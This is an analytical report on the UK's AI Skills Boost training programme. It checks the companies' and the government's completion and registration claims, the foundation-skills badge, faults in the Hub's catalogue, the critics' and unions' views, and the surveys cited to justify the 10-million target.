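Several partners have claimed to have trained more people than the total number of completions reported by all eleven founding partners. Most of these claims come from two DSIT press releases: *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*, which announced the million completions, and *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, published in June 2026.

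| Who gave the figure | Number | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven founding partners, through DSIT | 1,001,147 | June 2025 to January 2026 | Completed AI courses |
| Microsoft, January 2026 | More than 1.5 million | Not stated | People in the UK trained in AI |
| Microsoft, June 2026 | More than 1.5 million | "Over the past year" | People in the UK given free AI training |
| Google, January 2026 | 1.2 million | Since 2015 | People in Britain trained, subject not stated |
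| Accenture, June 2026 | More than 1 million | Not stated | People in the UK "reached", including with help to get online |
| Cisco, January 2026 | Close to 600,000 | Since 1998 | People in the UK trained in digital skills |

Differences in period and subject explain most of the gaps. Google's total covers more than ten years and averages under 10,000 people a month. Cisco's total goes back to 1998, and Cisco was not among the companies that reported to DSIT in January. Accenture's initiative helps people get online and build basic digital skills as well as AI skills, and its figure counts people "reached", a looser term than "trained".

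Microsoft's claim is harder to reconcile with the government's. Its UK chief executive, Darren Hardman, said in January that the company had "already trained" more than 1.5 million people, but he gave no starting date. Before the partnership existed, Microsoft had promised to train 1 million people by the end of 2025, so many of the 1.5 million had probably taken their training before June 2025, which would be enough to explain the January figure.

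It does not explain the figure from June. Microsoft's *London Tech Week 2026* (2026) reports Hardman as saying that the company had provided free training to more than 1.5 million people over the past year, which was almost exactly the programme's first year. By April 2026 the programme's total was 1.7 million completions. If each of Microsoft's learners had finished just one course, they would account for 88% of that total, leaving 200,000 for all the other partners and One Big Thing combined. A few more weeks of courses between April and June would not change these proportions much.

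Microsoft may have counted people who attended an event or started a course without finishing it. It seems at least as likely that the company repeated its January total and gave the wrong period for it, since the number was the same five months later even though Microsoft had continued to train people. Either way, the 1.5 million can't be taken as Microsoft's contribution to AI Skills Boost.

The company totals also cannot be added together. Microsoft, Google and Accenture claim 3.7 million people between them, but that sum could count one person twice, for a Google workshop in 2018 and a Microsoft course in 2025. Although DSIT's count has gaps, it is stricter than these claims because it has a starting date and includes only completed AI courses.

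### Registrations on the AI Skills Hub

The Hub counts people, and its records are separate from the companies' data. PwC UK announced on 28 January 2026 that more than 2,000 users had registered and started learning in the site's first seven months, or about ten a day. The site's catalogue had over 660 courses.

Registrations rose sharply once the government opened the free courses to every adult and publicised them nationally. The Hub had 55,952 registered learners on 19 March and 65,965 on 24 April, according to ministers' answers published by Parallel Parliament. The average daily rates were:

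28 January to 19 March: (55,952 − 2,000) ÷ 50 days ≈ 1,080 a day

19 March to 24 April: (65,965 − 55,952) ÷ 36 days ≈ 280 a day

The expansion brought people to the site, since even the lower rate was almost 30 times the rate before January. But the rate fell by about three-quarters within a few weeks. A surge after a launch is normal, and most of the first 54,000 people may have joined in the days when the courses were in the news. Three dates are too few to tell whether registrations had settled at around 280 a day by late April or were still falling.

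If the Hub kept registering 280 learners a day, it would have about 540,000 by the end of 2030, or 5% of the target. The programme therefore depends on the companies' own platforms and on workplace training. The first million completions also depended on them, since the Hub's 2,000 or so users would otherwise have had to finish about 500 courses each.

Between late January and late April, after the expansion, the Hub gained about 64,000 registered learners, while the programme's total rose by around 700,000 completions. New users would have needed to finish about 11 courses each to account for the rise. Some visitors may have followed a link from the Hub to a company's course without creating an account, but most of the growth probably took place outside the Hub.

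### Questions in Parliament

Members of both Houses have asked the government how many people finished courses through the Hub, and ministers have answered with the number who registered. On 16 March 2026, a member of the Lords asked how many users had "registered and completed a course", and what proportion came from groups the government had identified as digitally excluded. Lloyd replied on 13 April with the 55,952 registrations and the programme-wide figure of over 1 million courses, but did not give the number of completions for the Hub or the proportion of users from those groups.

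On 21 April an MP asked for the latest number of people who had taken courses through the Hub and the number of courses delivered. Narayan replied eight days later that it had not been possible to answer before Prorogation, the formal end of the parliamentary session. Parallel Parliament published the exchange.

An MP asked again on 21 May, and also asked what methods DSIT used to count people and courses. Narayan's 5 June answer, published by Parallel Parliament, gave the figure of 65,965 registrations and repeated the January total, but did not describe any methods. The registration figure was six weeks old by then. It dated from three days after the unanswered April question, so officials may well have gathered it to answer that question.

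The Hub had only about 2,000 users when DSIT published the total of a million courses. Both ministers wrote that the Hub "also hosts the AI Skills Boost programme" and mentioned the million courses in the same sentence, so a reader could easily think that people had taken those courses on the Hub.

Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason for withholding the Hub's own completions than for withholding the companies'. Lloyd explained in a February answer, published by Parallel Parliament, that UKRI is legally in charge of the Hub's user data and PwC processes it on UKRI's behalf. The Hub may have no record of whether a visitor finished a course hosted on a company's platform. But someone has to confirm that a learner has completed a foundation course before awarding the badge. The number of badges would be a simple measure of how many people had finished at least one course that met the national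 standard, but neither minister gave it.

### The rise to 1.7 million

In his answer of 5 June, Narayan promised a progress update "shortly". It came three days later, when the government announced at its AI Adoption Summit that people had completed over 1.7 million AI Skills Boost courses. Enterprise Nation dated the figure to April 2026.

The increase of about 700,000 appears fast compared with the first million, which took more than seven months. But the government did not explain how it compiled the new figure or say whether it included courses from the thirteen partners that joined in January. If those courses were included, part of the increase could come from having more contributors. If the new partners also submitted courses from before January, the later pace would look faster than it was. The eight partners announced in June, including Adobe and Pearson, joined too late to affect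 the April figure but could raise the next one in the same way.

The 1.7 million still appears to be the latest total. When the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade mentioned AI Skills Boost on 1 December, it gave no number of courses or learners. If the programme had kept up its spring pace, it would have passed 3 million completions by then, which ministers would normally want to announce. Growth may have slowed, but the missing figure may also be a result of DSIT's abolition in July.

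### The pace needed for 10 million

The two totals are enough for a rough estimate of the programme's speed. The first covers about seven and a half months, from Starmer's announcement to late January. The second adds about three months:

1,001,147 ÷ 7.5 months ≈ 133,000 completions a month

(1,700,000 − 1,001,147) ÷ 3 months ≈ 230,000 completions a month

If every completion were by a different person, the programme would need another 8.3 million in the 56 months from the end of April 2026 to the end of 2030, or about 148,000 a month. The spring pace was well above that. But many people take more than one course. An HMRC official who finished the Copilot training and two parts of One Big Thing might account for three completions. The more courses each person takes, the more completions the programme needs each month to reach the same number of people by 2030.

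| Average courses per person | People represented by 1.7 million completions | Completions needed for 10 million people | Needed each month to the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 million | 10 million | 148,000 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 million | 15 million | 238,000 |
| 2 | 850,000 | 20 million | 327,000 |
| 3 | 570,000 | 30 million | 505,000 |

At 230,000 completions a month, the programme would reach its target only if learners averaged fewer than about one and a half courses each. If they averaged two, monthly completions would have to be more than 40% higher than they were in the spring. DSIT did not publish the average, so the totals don't show whether the programme is on track to reach its target.

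The estimated pace also depends on the exact dates. The first data, which the companies sent in January, may have stopped at the end of December, and "April" could mean the first day of the month or the last. Depending on the dates, the later pace was between 175,000 and 350,000 completions a month. On the least favourable dates, the pace would have risen only from about 149,000 a month up to December to 175,000 afterwards. If "by 2030" means the start of that year, only 44 months remain after April 2026, and the programme needs 189,000 completions a month at one course per person, or 416,000 at two.

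Assuming a steady monthly pace is a simplification. One Big Thing produced a burst of completions over four months, but it may not contribute on that scale again because the civil service chooses a new subject for it each year. Large employers could also produce bursts. Microsoft reported in June that NHS England was extending Copilot to more than 500,000 clinicians and support staff. If the NHS made each of them take a short course first, as HMRC did, and the partners included those courses in their data, this would add more completions than two months at the spring pace.

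## What the courses teach and what reviewers found

When Kendall opened the AI Skills Hub to every adult in January 2026, the site offered fourteen free foundation courses and several hundred others. Skills England had assessed the fourteen, and people who finished one could earn a government-backed badge. The others were mostly links to courses on outside providers' websites. In this wider catalogue, reviewers soon found listings for courses that no longer existed, courses that charged fees, and a lesson based on American law. The concern with the foundation courses is that a learner could earn the same badge after 20 minutes or after a day.

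PwC UK said on the day of the announcement that the catalogue had over 660 courses, while FE Week found more than 590 later that week. PwC may have removed some in between or counted them differently. By either count, the foundation courses were about 2% of the catalogue.

*Free AI classes now open to every UK adult* (Wade, 2026) described signing up as a process in which a learner opened the AI Skills Boost page, followed a banner to the catalogue, chose a course, filled in a registration form and confirmed an email address. This took Wade less than five minutes. A blue symbol marked the courses that covered all the foundation skills.

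### The six foundation skills

In Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026), the agency lists six skills in three groups.

| Group | Skill | Why Skills England includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Writing clear instructions for AI tools | Clearer instructions produce better and more accurate answers |
| Technical | Using AI tools for routine processes and tasks | Drafting messages or organising information this way saves time |
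| Non-technical | Using simple software that automates work tasks | People can automate jobs such as sending reminders without writing code |
| Non-technical | Adjusting how an AI tool works | Settings control the tone of writing, privacy and safety |
| Responsible and ethical | Understanding the risks and consequences of using AI | AI makes mistakes, so people must decide when to rely on it |
| Responsible and ethical | Analysing information using AI tools | People can check results, spot errors and recognise trends |

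The groups come from a report that Skills England published in October 2025 with Nisreen Ameen of Royal Holloway, University of London. The report found that many employers, especially small ones, did not understand what "AI skills" meant or what their staff needed to learn. A short public list is a sensible response. The report's framework was more detailed and described skills separately for entry-level staff, mid-level staff and managers.

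The benchmark lists skills but does not define how good an instruction should be, which errors a learner should be able to spot, or how long the training should last. A course could spend an hour or a few sentences on the risks of AI and still cover that skill.

The ethical group also covers less about ethics than its name suggests. Smith, the chair of Skills England, described the analysis skill as using "simple AI dashboards to interpret data trends", which is mainly a data skill. Skills England put it in the ethical group because people who can analyse information are better able to check what an AI tool produces. That is reasonable, but it leaves one of the six skills to cover every other risk.

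Sue Pember, policy lead at the adult education network HOLEX, told FE Week that it was unclear how the courses related to national digital skills standards. One such standard now covers AI in more detail. *The AI-embedded Essential Digital Skills Framework*, which the charity FutureDotNow produced with DSIT, lists 25 tasks that workers should be able to do. They include recognising scams that use AI, and being careful about sharing information online because companies may use it to train AI systems or make automated decisions about people. The benchmark's closest equivalent is its mention of privacy settings.

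### What earns the badge

To earn the badge, a learner must complete one AI Skills Boost course that covers all six skills. Skills England mentions no test. Smith nevertheless wrote that the badge confirms that people "have learned all the AI foundation skills", and suggested that they put it on their CVs. Completing a course is weaker evidence of learning than Smith implies, because a person can click through an online lesson without learning much. Individual providers may set their own quizzes, but the badge does not require a common test.

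Learning News compared a new employee who has the badge to one with a health and safety or first aid certificate. This overrates the badge, because even a basic workplace first aid certificate in Britain normally requires six hours of training and an assessment. The badge is more useful to an employer as a sign that someone has been introduced to the main ideas and is interested in the subject.

Skills England has given two accounts of how the courses came to match the benchmark. Smith wrote that the agency supported DSIT by developing the benchmark, and that the programme's courses had been assessed against it. Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work* (2026) describes companies as using the benchmark "to create" their courses. Both could be true if some companies adapted old courses and others wrote new ones. But Skills England published the benchmark on the day the courses went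 live, so any company that used it to write one of these courses must have seen it before publication.

Smith said industry experts had helped develop the benchmark, but did not say whether they worked for the companies whose courses would be measured against it. He also did not name the assessors, describe how they tested a course against each skill, or say whether any course had failed. Without those details, employers have to take the assessment on trust.

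The courses also vary greatly in length. The Hub advertised a range from 20 minutes to a day, and McCann (2026), in *UK Launches Free AI Training to Prepare 10 Million Workers*, put the longest at nine hours. The Pygge, a satirical column in the New Statesman, added up the advertised time for all fourteen. The Pygge (2026), in *Liz Kendall’s (almost) all-American AI school*, found 2,250 minutes of teaching, which gives an average:

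2,250 minutes ÷ 14 courses ≈ 161 minutes

The typical course was therefore much longer than the "under 20 minutes" that DSIT advertised. But a 20-minute course that covers six skills has just over three minutes for each. An employer who sees the badge cannot tell whether its holder studied for 20 minutes or nine hours.

### Examples of the courses

Sage, a British accounting software company, provided one of the shorter foundation courses, which The Pygge found lasted 30 minutes. It was probably AI Fundamentals. In *Free AI training for all*, Sage's chief executive, Steve Hare, said that course gives people the skills to use AI responsibly. Half an hour allows five minutes for each of the six skills, which is enough to introduce them but leaves little time to practise.

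Smith named Accenture, Google, IBM and Microsoft among the companies that had developed courses for the programme. Wade listed one from each: Accenture's Digital Skills: Artificial Intelligence, Google's Introduction to Generative AI, IBM's Getting started with AI, and Learn AI for Business Success, by Microsoft and the online business school Founderz. Together they covered how AI has developed, how to write instructions for it, and how to use it in real work. Wade did not say which of the four carried the blue symbol, so some may have been only in the wider catalogue.

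Google's course shows why the assessment method matters. A school page hosted by OnCourse Systems reproduces Google's description of its badge for Introduction to Generative AI. It describes a very short introductory course on what generative AI is, how people use it, how it differs from older machine learning methods, and Google's tools for building AI applications. The description does not mention writing instructions, automating tasks or checking results, and Google teaches responsible AI in a separate course. If the version on the Hub was the same and counted towards the foundation badge, it is hard to see how it covered all six skills, though Google may have added material or Skills England may have accepted brief mentions.

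The course also seems better suited to someone who wants to understand or build AI applications than to an office worker who wants help with routine paperwork. The two aims overlap, but the benchmark is mainly about the second.

### Paid and missing courses in the catalogue

The claim that 60% of the Hub's courses charged fees comes from FE Week, which analysed the course list in the week of the launch. Microsoft, Google and Amazon supplied 137 of the courses, and only four of those required payment. Around 60% of the whole list did. Taking the list as 590 courses, the two findings imply the following:

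590 × 60% = 354 paid courses

354 − 4 = 350 paid courses from other providers

350 ÷ (590 − 137) ≈ 77%

The figures are consistent with each other. About 3% of the three technology companies' courses had a fee, compared with roughly three-quarters of other providers' courses. The Hub listed full university master's programmes as well as short lessons, so a high share of paid courses is plausible.

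Later critics repeated the 60% figure, including in Computer Weekly's *The UK government’s AI skills programme betrays UK workers*. That article added that some courses marked as free were not, but it did not describe a separate count. The figure therefore rests on one newspaper's analysis. It is probably about right for late January 2026, but it does not apply to the foundation courses, which were free.

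DSIT promised "free AI training for all" in its headline, but the text below said that only a selection of courses was free, which a visitor could easily miss. Pember said the site asked people to pay "within a few clicks", which risked excluding those who most needed help. She also feared that the Hub could become a marketing tool for expensive courses.

The Telegraph reported more basic faults, according to a summary by evinfo.info. It said that some listed courses did not exist and that learners could not complete others. It also said that some were more than two decades old or required people to attend workshops in rural Canada. The summary does not say how many of the 600 courses were affected, so the severity of the problem is unclear. Even a few such entries suggest that nobody had opened every link before the national launch, although PwC described the listed courses as "high-quality".

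Mahad Kalam, a web developer, objected in *The UK paid £4.1 million for a bookmarks site* that the Hub only linked to other sites. He gave the example of a course on Trailhead, Salesforce's free training platform, which he was "fairly certain" had existed before the government awarded PwC the contract. He was probably right, but a course can still be good if it is old. Age matters more for lessons on what current AI tools can do, because that changes within months.

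### The copyright course

The best-documented error was in a one-hour course on AI and intellectual property. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for AI companies to license the work they use for training, noticed it on 28 January. The course explained "fair use", an American legal doctrine that lets people use copyrighted material without permission in some circumstances. Lovelace reported in *UK government is embroiled in controversy over flagship AI training hub* that the course presented the doctrine without saying that it does not apply in the UK.

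American courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors: its purpose and character, the nature of the original work, how much of the work was used, and the effect on the market for it. The UK instead has "fair dealing", which permits copying only for particular purposes, such as criticism, news reporting or parody. A British worker who relied on the course could wrongly conclude that a use was lawful.

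VinciWorks, the London company that wrote the course, told Lovelace that it had no connection with the Hub. Its marketing chief, Shmuli Goldberg, said the company had written the course for a global audience and that nobody had consulted VinciWorks before the Hub linked to the course. He accepted that the wording could have been clearer, and VinciWorks changed the course to explain that fair use is an American doctrine.

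Goldberg also accused the site's owners of using the material "without permission". If the Hub only linked to a page VinciWorks had already made public, it probably did not need permission under UK copyright law. More seriously, whoever compiled the catalogue had apparently not asked VinciWorks whether the course suited British learners.

The page disappeared from the Hub shortly after Lovelace asked DSIT about it. That evening, DSIT said it took the accuracy of the Hub's content seriously and had temporarily removed the course for review "in line with our framework". It did not answer Lovelace's question about whether anyone had reviewed the course before launch. According to Newton-Rex, this was the only course on the Hub that mentioned concerns about intellectual property.

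The course was not one of the fourteen, since Sage was the only British provider of a foundation course and VinciWorks is based in London. The error therefore shows how little the rest of the catalogue had been checked, but it is not evidence about the quality of Skills England's assessment.

### Accessibility and design

Faults in the website affected everyone, including people who only wanted a foundation course. Kalam reported that PwC admitted the site did not fully meet accessibility standards, which are meant to ensure that disabled people can use a website. He also found that the enrolment button was tiny and that a skills analysis tool advertised at the top of the site was closed to the public.

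Content Design London held an online review of the site by content designers and other web specialists, including staff from the BBC and Citizens Advice. The firm's *AI Skills Hub* reports at least ten errors found in the first three minutes of looking at the AI Skills Boost page. The reviewers criticised the hard-to-read centred text, the poor heading structure and the unexplained difference between the names "Skills Hub" and "Skills Boost". Some could not tell whether the site was for beginners, or for people outside work.

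One reviewer noticed that the registration form asked about agriculture, construction, transport and the creative industries, although the site was presented as being for everyone. The form had apparently not been updated to reflect the Hub's expansion beyond its original industries.

The firm concluded that a single page linking to the fourteen courses would have been enough, and such a page would have served most beginners well. However, the firm sells the kind of work it said was missing, and its reviewers inspected the site without watching ordinary learners use it. Wade's quick registration suggests at least some people had no trouble. The firm offered no evidence that a machine had written the site, as it claimed. Its accessibility criticism is stronger, because PwC had conceded the point.

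The firm then sent UKRI a freedom of information request. According to Content Design London's *What 6 FOI requests reveal about government campaign websites*, UKRI replied that PwC had run workshops, focus groups and user testing, and would publish the evidence in a white paper, which had not appeared when the firm wrote. UKRI's reply did not show that disabled people had taken part in the testing. The firm had also asked how the Hub's courses were chosen, but its account of the replies includes no selection criteria.

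In August 2026, DSIT put out a tender for a single site, which should end the confusion over the two names. The supplier will have to check the courses. By then, the programme had begun to offer more than links. ICAEW said in June that partners would support the foundation courses with events and training led by instructors, which should help people who struggle to learn alone online.

### Whether AI companies should write the courses

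Two opinion articles in February 2026 argued that the programme was teaching the wrong things. Tania Duarte of the non-profit We and AI wrote the Computer Weekly article with nine co-authors. Tech Policy Press published the other, *The Real Cost of the UK’s ‘Free AI Training for All’* (Carmi, Duarte and colleagues, 2026). All five of its authors also signed the Computer Weekly article, so the two should count as one group's view.

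The group argued that companies that sell AI have no reason to teach people when to avoid it. In its view, the companies' courses train people to be better workers and customers but omit several things citizens need to know: their rights when an organisation uses AI on them, how to negotiate over its use at work, and whether a task needs AI at all. Carmi and colleagues wrote that the Hub left people no room to be "resisters or avoiders".

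They wanted the government to fund independent teaching through local organisations. In July 2025 they had joined an open letter asking for materials that did not focus on particular companies or tools. According to Computer Weekly, the education and technology departments agreed to meet them, then withdrew the offer. Some of the authors run organisations that teach or campaign for AI literacy, so they might benefit from such funding, as the companies might from the courses.

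The benchmark addresses part of this criticism. Skills England wants learners to understand risks so that they can decide when to rely on AI and when to use their own judgement, but it explains this mainly in terms of accuracy. A worker who follows the benchmark would learn to check an AI-written letter for mistakes, but not necessarily to ask whether a grieving customer should receive one. The benchmark does not mention workers' rights or negotiation.

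Neither article examines the lessons in any of the fourteen courses. The articles show that the benchmark and the choice of providers make a narrow course likely, but a company could still have written a good lesson on when not to use AI. The description of Google's introductory course supports their point about products, because it includes Google's own tools. But someone who learns to write clear instructions for one chatbot can use most of that skill with another, although knowledge of menus and settings is less transferable.

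The Institute for Public Policy Research, a centre-left think tank, made a milder version of the same argument. In a BBC report that Capital FM republished as *Govt offers UK adults free AI training for work*, its senior research fellow Roa Powell said that "short technical courses alone" were not enough. She wanted workers to also have help with judgement, critical thinking, leadership and physical skills. Her view is compatible with offering the short courses as a first step.

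Supporters think that step is worth taking. Sharron Gunn, head of BCS, the professional body for IT, welcomed the programme and told the BBC that businesses of all sizes needed teams with "a benchmarked level of AI skills". She added that the responsibility should not fall only on workers, since board members also needed to know enough to question executives' technology decisions. Marjoribanks (2026), in *Free AI training for all adults*, recommended the courses to members of the Scottish accountancy body ICAS because many accountants wanted to use AI but lacked training and experience, and the courses were free, flexible and practical, and covered risks and ethics.

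The companies' courses were also ready and covered tools that many people use at work. An independent course would have taken time to write and would still have needed to show learners a real product. Waiting also has a drawback, because in many organisations people learn to use AI informally, through trial and error, as Slater (2026) observed in *AI skills at work*, a Skills England article published that June. A 30-minute lesson that warns them to check AI's answers is better than leaving them to learn that way.

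Slater also warned that employees given AI tools may still lack the judgement to use them well, which is close to the critics' position. The disagreement is mostly about whether suppliers can teach that judgement. The government could settle part of it by commissioning one independent lesson on when not to use AI and requiring it for the badge, while the companies continue to teach the rest.

### Digital sovereignty

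The same critics objected that a national programme should not depend on American companies. Their concern was digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology and data it relies on. Computer Weekly quoted Kendall's remark that AI was "far too important a technology to depend entirely on other countries", and contrasted it with a programme that taught people to use foreign products. Computer Weekly also pointed to France, where President Macron's government had said it would replace American technology with products from local suppliers, and to Microsoft's admission that US authorities can demand data from American cloud companies wherever they store it.

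Both February articles wrongly said that all fourteen courses came from large US organisations. The Pygge had made the same mistake on 28 January and corrected it that day, after learning of Sage's course. The corrected version, "all but one", still treats Accenture as American, although its headquarters are in Dublin. The column also counted two British companies among the eleven founding partners, when there are three: Barclays, BT and Sage.

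By The Pygge's count, Sage's 30 minutes were 1.3% of the total teaching time and most of the rest came from American firms, so the critics were still right that the courses were mostly American. The wider catalogue had more British material. It included a course from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, but that course covered the mathematics of machine learning and was hardly a substitute for a beginner's course.

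Carmi and colleagues feared that training would tie people to a supplier. They cited an internal Google slide about getting the company's products into schools, which was released in an American court case: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." The slide was about children, and an adult who takes one short course is less likely to form a lasting attachment.

The dependence also began long before AI Skills Boost. The Pygge cited data from Tussell, a company that tracks public contracts, showing that the UK government had spent more than £10 billion with the programme's American partners over the previous decade. Free lessons probably add little to the dependence compared with those purchases. A British university's course would also have to use American chatbots if its students had those at work. The sovereignty argument is therefore a stronger case for changing what the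 government buys than for changing who teaches the foundation courses.

### What trade unions asked for

Unions focused more on how employers introduce AI than on the lessons. In DSIT's January press release, Mike Clancy of Prospect called for workers to have "a real voice in the process". He also wanted a coordinated workforce plan, because employers who cut junior and graduate jobs now could be short of experienced staff later.

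The Trades Union Congress (TUC), to which most large British unions belong, took a similar view. Its assistant general secretary, Kate Bell, told the Morning Star that the government had taken "tentative first steps" by recognising the importance of workers and unions in AI adoption. She said most working people were not against AI, but many associated it with surveillance, pay cuts set by algorithms and the threat of unemployment. The TUC asked for investment in skills, new rights, and a role for workers in shaping how companies develop and use AI.

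According to Workplace Journal, the TUC wanted the government to attach conditions to public investment in AI, so that the money supported workers instead of replacing them. It also wanted workers to share in any productivity gains through better pay, training and collective bargaining, and to have stronger legal protection against harm from AI at work. On its own website, the TUC argued that unions should have a say in "whether and how" employers adopt AI, which goes well beyond the benchmark's advice on when an individual should rely on a tool.

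Carmi and colleagues complained that the government claimed to have consulted unions but did not name any. DSIT named Clancy in its press release, but as a member of the panel advising the AI and the Future of Work Unit. It did not say that he or any other union representative had helped choose or design the courses. None of the 24 partners in January was a union.

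## The surveys and economic models behind the target

DSIT justified AI Skills Boost with economic estimates and with surveys in which few workers felt confident using AI and few businesses had adopted it. The surveys support the view that many people needed training, but they were between about nine months and more than two years old when DSIT cited them in the January 2026 press release. DSIT's estimate for the programme itself, over £7.5 billion a year, assumes a 1% gain in each worker's output. The press release's larger figures, £140 billion and £400 billion, are estimates of what AI could add to the whole economy.

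None of these figures explains why the target is 10 million workers. The closest match is in a note to Skills England's October 2025 press release, *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap*. According to the note, research for DSIT had found that AI would be part of the job for around 10 million workers by 2035. DSIT did not cite this research when it raised the target three months later, and 2035 is five years after the programme's deadline.

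### Workers' confidence

In *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*, DSIT wrote that "research published today" had found only 21% of UK workers felt confident using AI at work. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) came out that day, but its data came from a survey that the polling company Ipsos had carried out almost two years earlier, from 29 February to 7 March 2024. That was 15 months before Starmer announced the partnership.

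Ipsos drew a random sample of 1,189 adults and asked the 591 who were in work how confident they felt in their "ability to use Artificial Intelligence (AI) tools" in the workplace. 21% felt confident, 25% felt unconfident, and 49% felt neither. DSIT's "only 21%" is accurate, but readers could take it to mean that everyone else felt unconfident. With a sample of this size, the true share who felt confident could easily be three percentage points higher or lower.

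Many of these people had little experience to judge themselves by, since only 36% had used AI at work in the previous month. A better argument for the programme is that 84% had done no AI training in the previous year.

People in work who took the survey thought the most important skills were understanding AI's risks, keeping information safe and judging whether AI's answers were accurate. Asked about daily life, 40% of people felt confident communicating with AI systems, but only 15% felt confident keeping their information safe when using them. The first skill in Skills England's benchmark, writing clear instructions, is therefore close to what people already felt best able to do, but the benchmark barely covers privacy, where they felt much less confident.

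### The share of businesses using AI

The claim that 1 in 6 UK businesses used AI "as of mid-2025" comes from DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026). The research companies IFF Research and Technopolis telephoned the person responsible for technology at 3,500 private businesses between 12 February and 2 May 2025, so "spring 2025" would be more accurate. They found that 16% of the businesses used at least one AI technology and another 5% planned to.

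The survey targeted firms with at least five employees and excluded public administration, education, and health and social care. It could not measure "shadow" use, where staff use AI tools without their employer's knowledge, so the share of firms where somebody used AI was probably higher than 16%.

The results only partly support training as the way to increase adoption. Firms' two most common reasons for not adopting AI were limited AI skills and not having identified a need for it. Just over half of all the businesses surveyed did not think AI was relevant to them. A free course might change some of these owners' minds, but they have little reason to look for one.

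### The gap between micro and large businesses

DSIT also said that micro businesses, those with fewer than 10 employees, were 45% less likely to adopt AI than large ones. It took the figures from a survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), in which 24.3% of micro businesses and 44.4% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI:

(44.4 − 24.3) ÷ 44.4 ≈ 45.3%

The calculation is correct. It gives the gap as a share of the large businesses' rate, and the gap itself is 20.1 percentage points.

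However, the 24.3% does not fit with the claim, in the previous sentence of the press release, that only 1 in 6 businesses used AI. Micro businesses make up 95% of the UK's 5.7 million businesses, according to Enterprise Research Centre's *The State of Small Business Britain* (2026), so the overall rate has to be close to theirs. Even if no larger business used AI at all, the overall rate would be:

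95% × 24.3% ≈ 23.1%

That is closer to 1 in 4 than 1 in 6. The two claims conflict because DSIT took them from different surveys. DSIT's own telephone survey found that 14% of micro businesses and 36% of large ones used AI, which fits an overall rate of 16%. By those figures, micro businesses were 61% less likely than large ones to use AI. If its own survey was right, DSIT understated the gap by taking it from the other survey.

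Timing may explain part of the difference between the surveys. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at the University of Cambridge, gives the year of the ONS's 44% figure for large firms, 2025, but not the month. If the ONS collected it late in the year, adoption had several more months to rise. The samples also differ, because the ONS includes businesses with no employees, which are about three-quarters of all UK businesses, while DSIT's researchers looked for firms with at least five employees.

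### Small firms that lacked skills

In January 2026, Tina McKenzie said that 46% of small businesses "don't yet have the skills or knowledge" to use AI well, but the data behind that figure were more than two years old. The figure comes from *Redefining Intelligence* (Russell and Quist, 2024), a report for the Federation of Small Businesses (FSB). The FSB surveyed 816 of its members online from 14 to 28 September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. It invited members by email and social media, and weighted the answers to match its own membership, which may differ from small businesses in general.

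The original wording was also broader than McKenzie's. The 46% were owners who said that "they or their workforce" lacked the knowledge or skills to use AI successfully. The figure combines several answers. In the same survey, 32% of owners did not know how AI could benefit their business, 26% said they lacked the skills to use it, and 20% were concerned about their workforce's skills. An owner could therefore be among the 46% without having staff who needed training.

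The programme's short introductory courses could still suit many of these owners. Only 8% planned to invest in AI training for their staff over the next two years, so free courses might reach employees who would otherwise get no AI training.

A newer survey suggests that the figure may still be about right. In May 2026, 46% of small and medium-sized businesses named a lack of skills as an obstacle, and 53% named cost, according to Enterprise Nation's *One in five small businesses regularly use AI*. The match on skills is partly a coincidence, since the questions and samples were different.

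### Newer figures on AI use and confidence

Surveys since late 2025 have all found more businesses using AI than DSIT's 16%, but their results range from about a fifth to more than half. The FSB surveyed its members again in November 2025, and National Technology News reported the results in *FSB says AI fears preventing small businesses from adding £42bn*. The British Chambers of Commerce (BCC) published its survey with researchers at the University of Essex, who summarised it in ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption*. YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* gives figures for workers, as does the ONS, which brought its data together in July 2026.

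| Source | When | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | June 2026 | Businesses with 10 or more employees | 35% use at least one AI technology |
| ONS | June 2026 | Businesses with fewer than 10 employees | 28% use at least one AI technology |
| BCC survey | Early 2026 | Nearly 700 firms | 54% use AI |
| FSB survey | November 2025 | 904 small business owners | 55% use AI |
| Enterprise Nation | May 2026 | 1,320 small and medium-sized businesses | 21% use AI regularly |
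| YouGov | 2026 | Workers in Britain | 32% use AI in their current job |
| ONS | May to June 2026 | Employed and self-employed people | 55% use AI for work or education |

The wording of the questions explains much of the range. Enterprise Nation's 21% covers only regular use, while the BCC's 54% includes any use of AI. Etheridge and Morais, in *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, found that most firms in the BCC survey relied on widely available tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and only about one in ten had a system tailored to its own work. Members of a business organisation who choose to answer a survey on AI may also be more interested in AI than other owners. The ONS has by far the largest sample, with 38,637 businesses in June 2026, although only 26.7% of those it contacted responded.

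The newer ONS figures also show how a percentage like DSIT's 45% can mislead. By June 2026, 49% of large businesses and 28% of micro businesses used AI. The gap had grown slightly, from 20 percentage points to 21, even though DSIT's calculation would suggest progress, with micro businesses 43% less likely than large ones to use AI, rather than 45%.

The ONS found that, among businesses with 10 or more employees that used AI, only 10% used it extensively. Of all businesses that size, just 11% said more than half of their workforce had received AI training. These figures are probably the best recent evidence that the programme still has many people to reach.

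The newer figures on confidence are harder to compare, because none of them comes from a repeat of Ipsos's question:

- Henley Business School surveyed 2,900 UK workers in 2026, and 11% said they felt confident about AI at work, according to Compare the Cloud's *UK workers report AI change fatigue for second straight year*. Caution was the most common feeling, at 28%.
- In research from July 2026, three-quarters of decision-makers but only 44% of junior employees felt confident using AI at work (Compare the Cloud's *UK workers are teaching themselves AI as employers lag on training*).
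- Hable, a firm that sells training, found that 71% of workers felt "somewhat or very confident", as Williams (2026), in *UK staff confident with AI but lack training & strategy*, reported. It surveyed only 262 people, many of them in the public sector.

Confidence barely changed between 2025 and 2026 in Henley's survey, which is a better guide to change because Henley ran the same survey in both years. DSIT's 21%, Hable's 71% and Henley's 11% come from different surveys, so they do not show that confidence more than tripled (from 21% to 71%) or halved (from 21% to 11%).

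### Why rising AI use is not evidence for the programme

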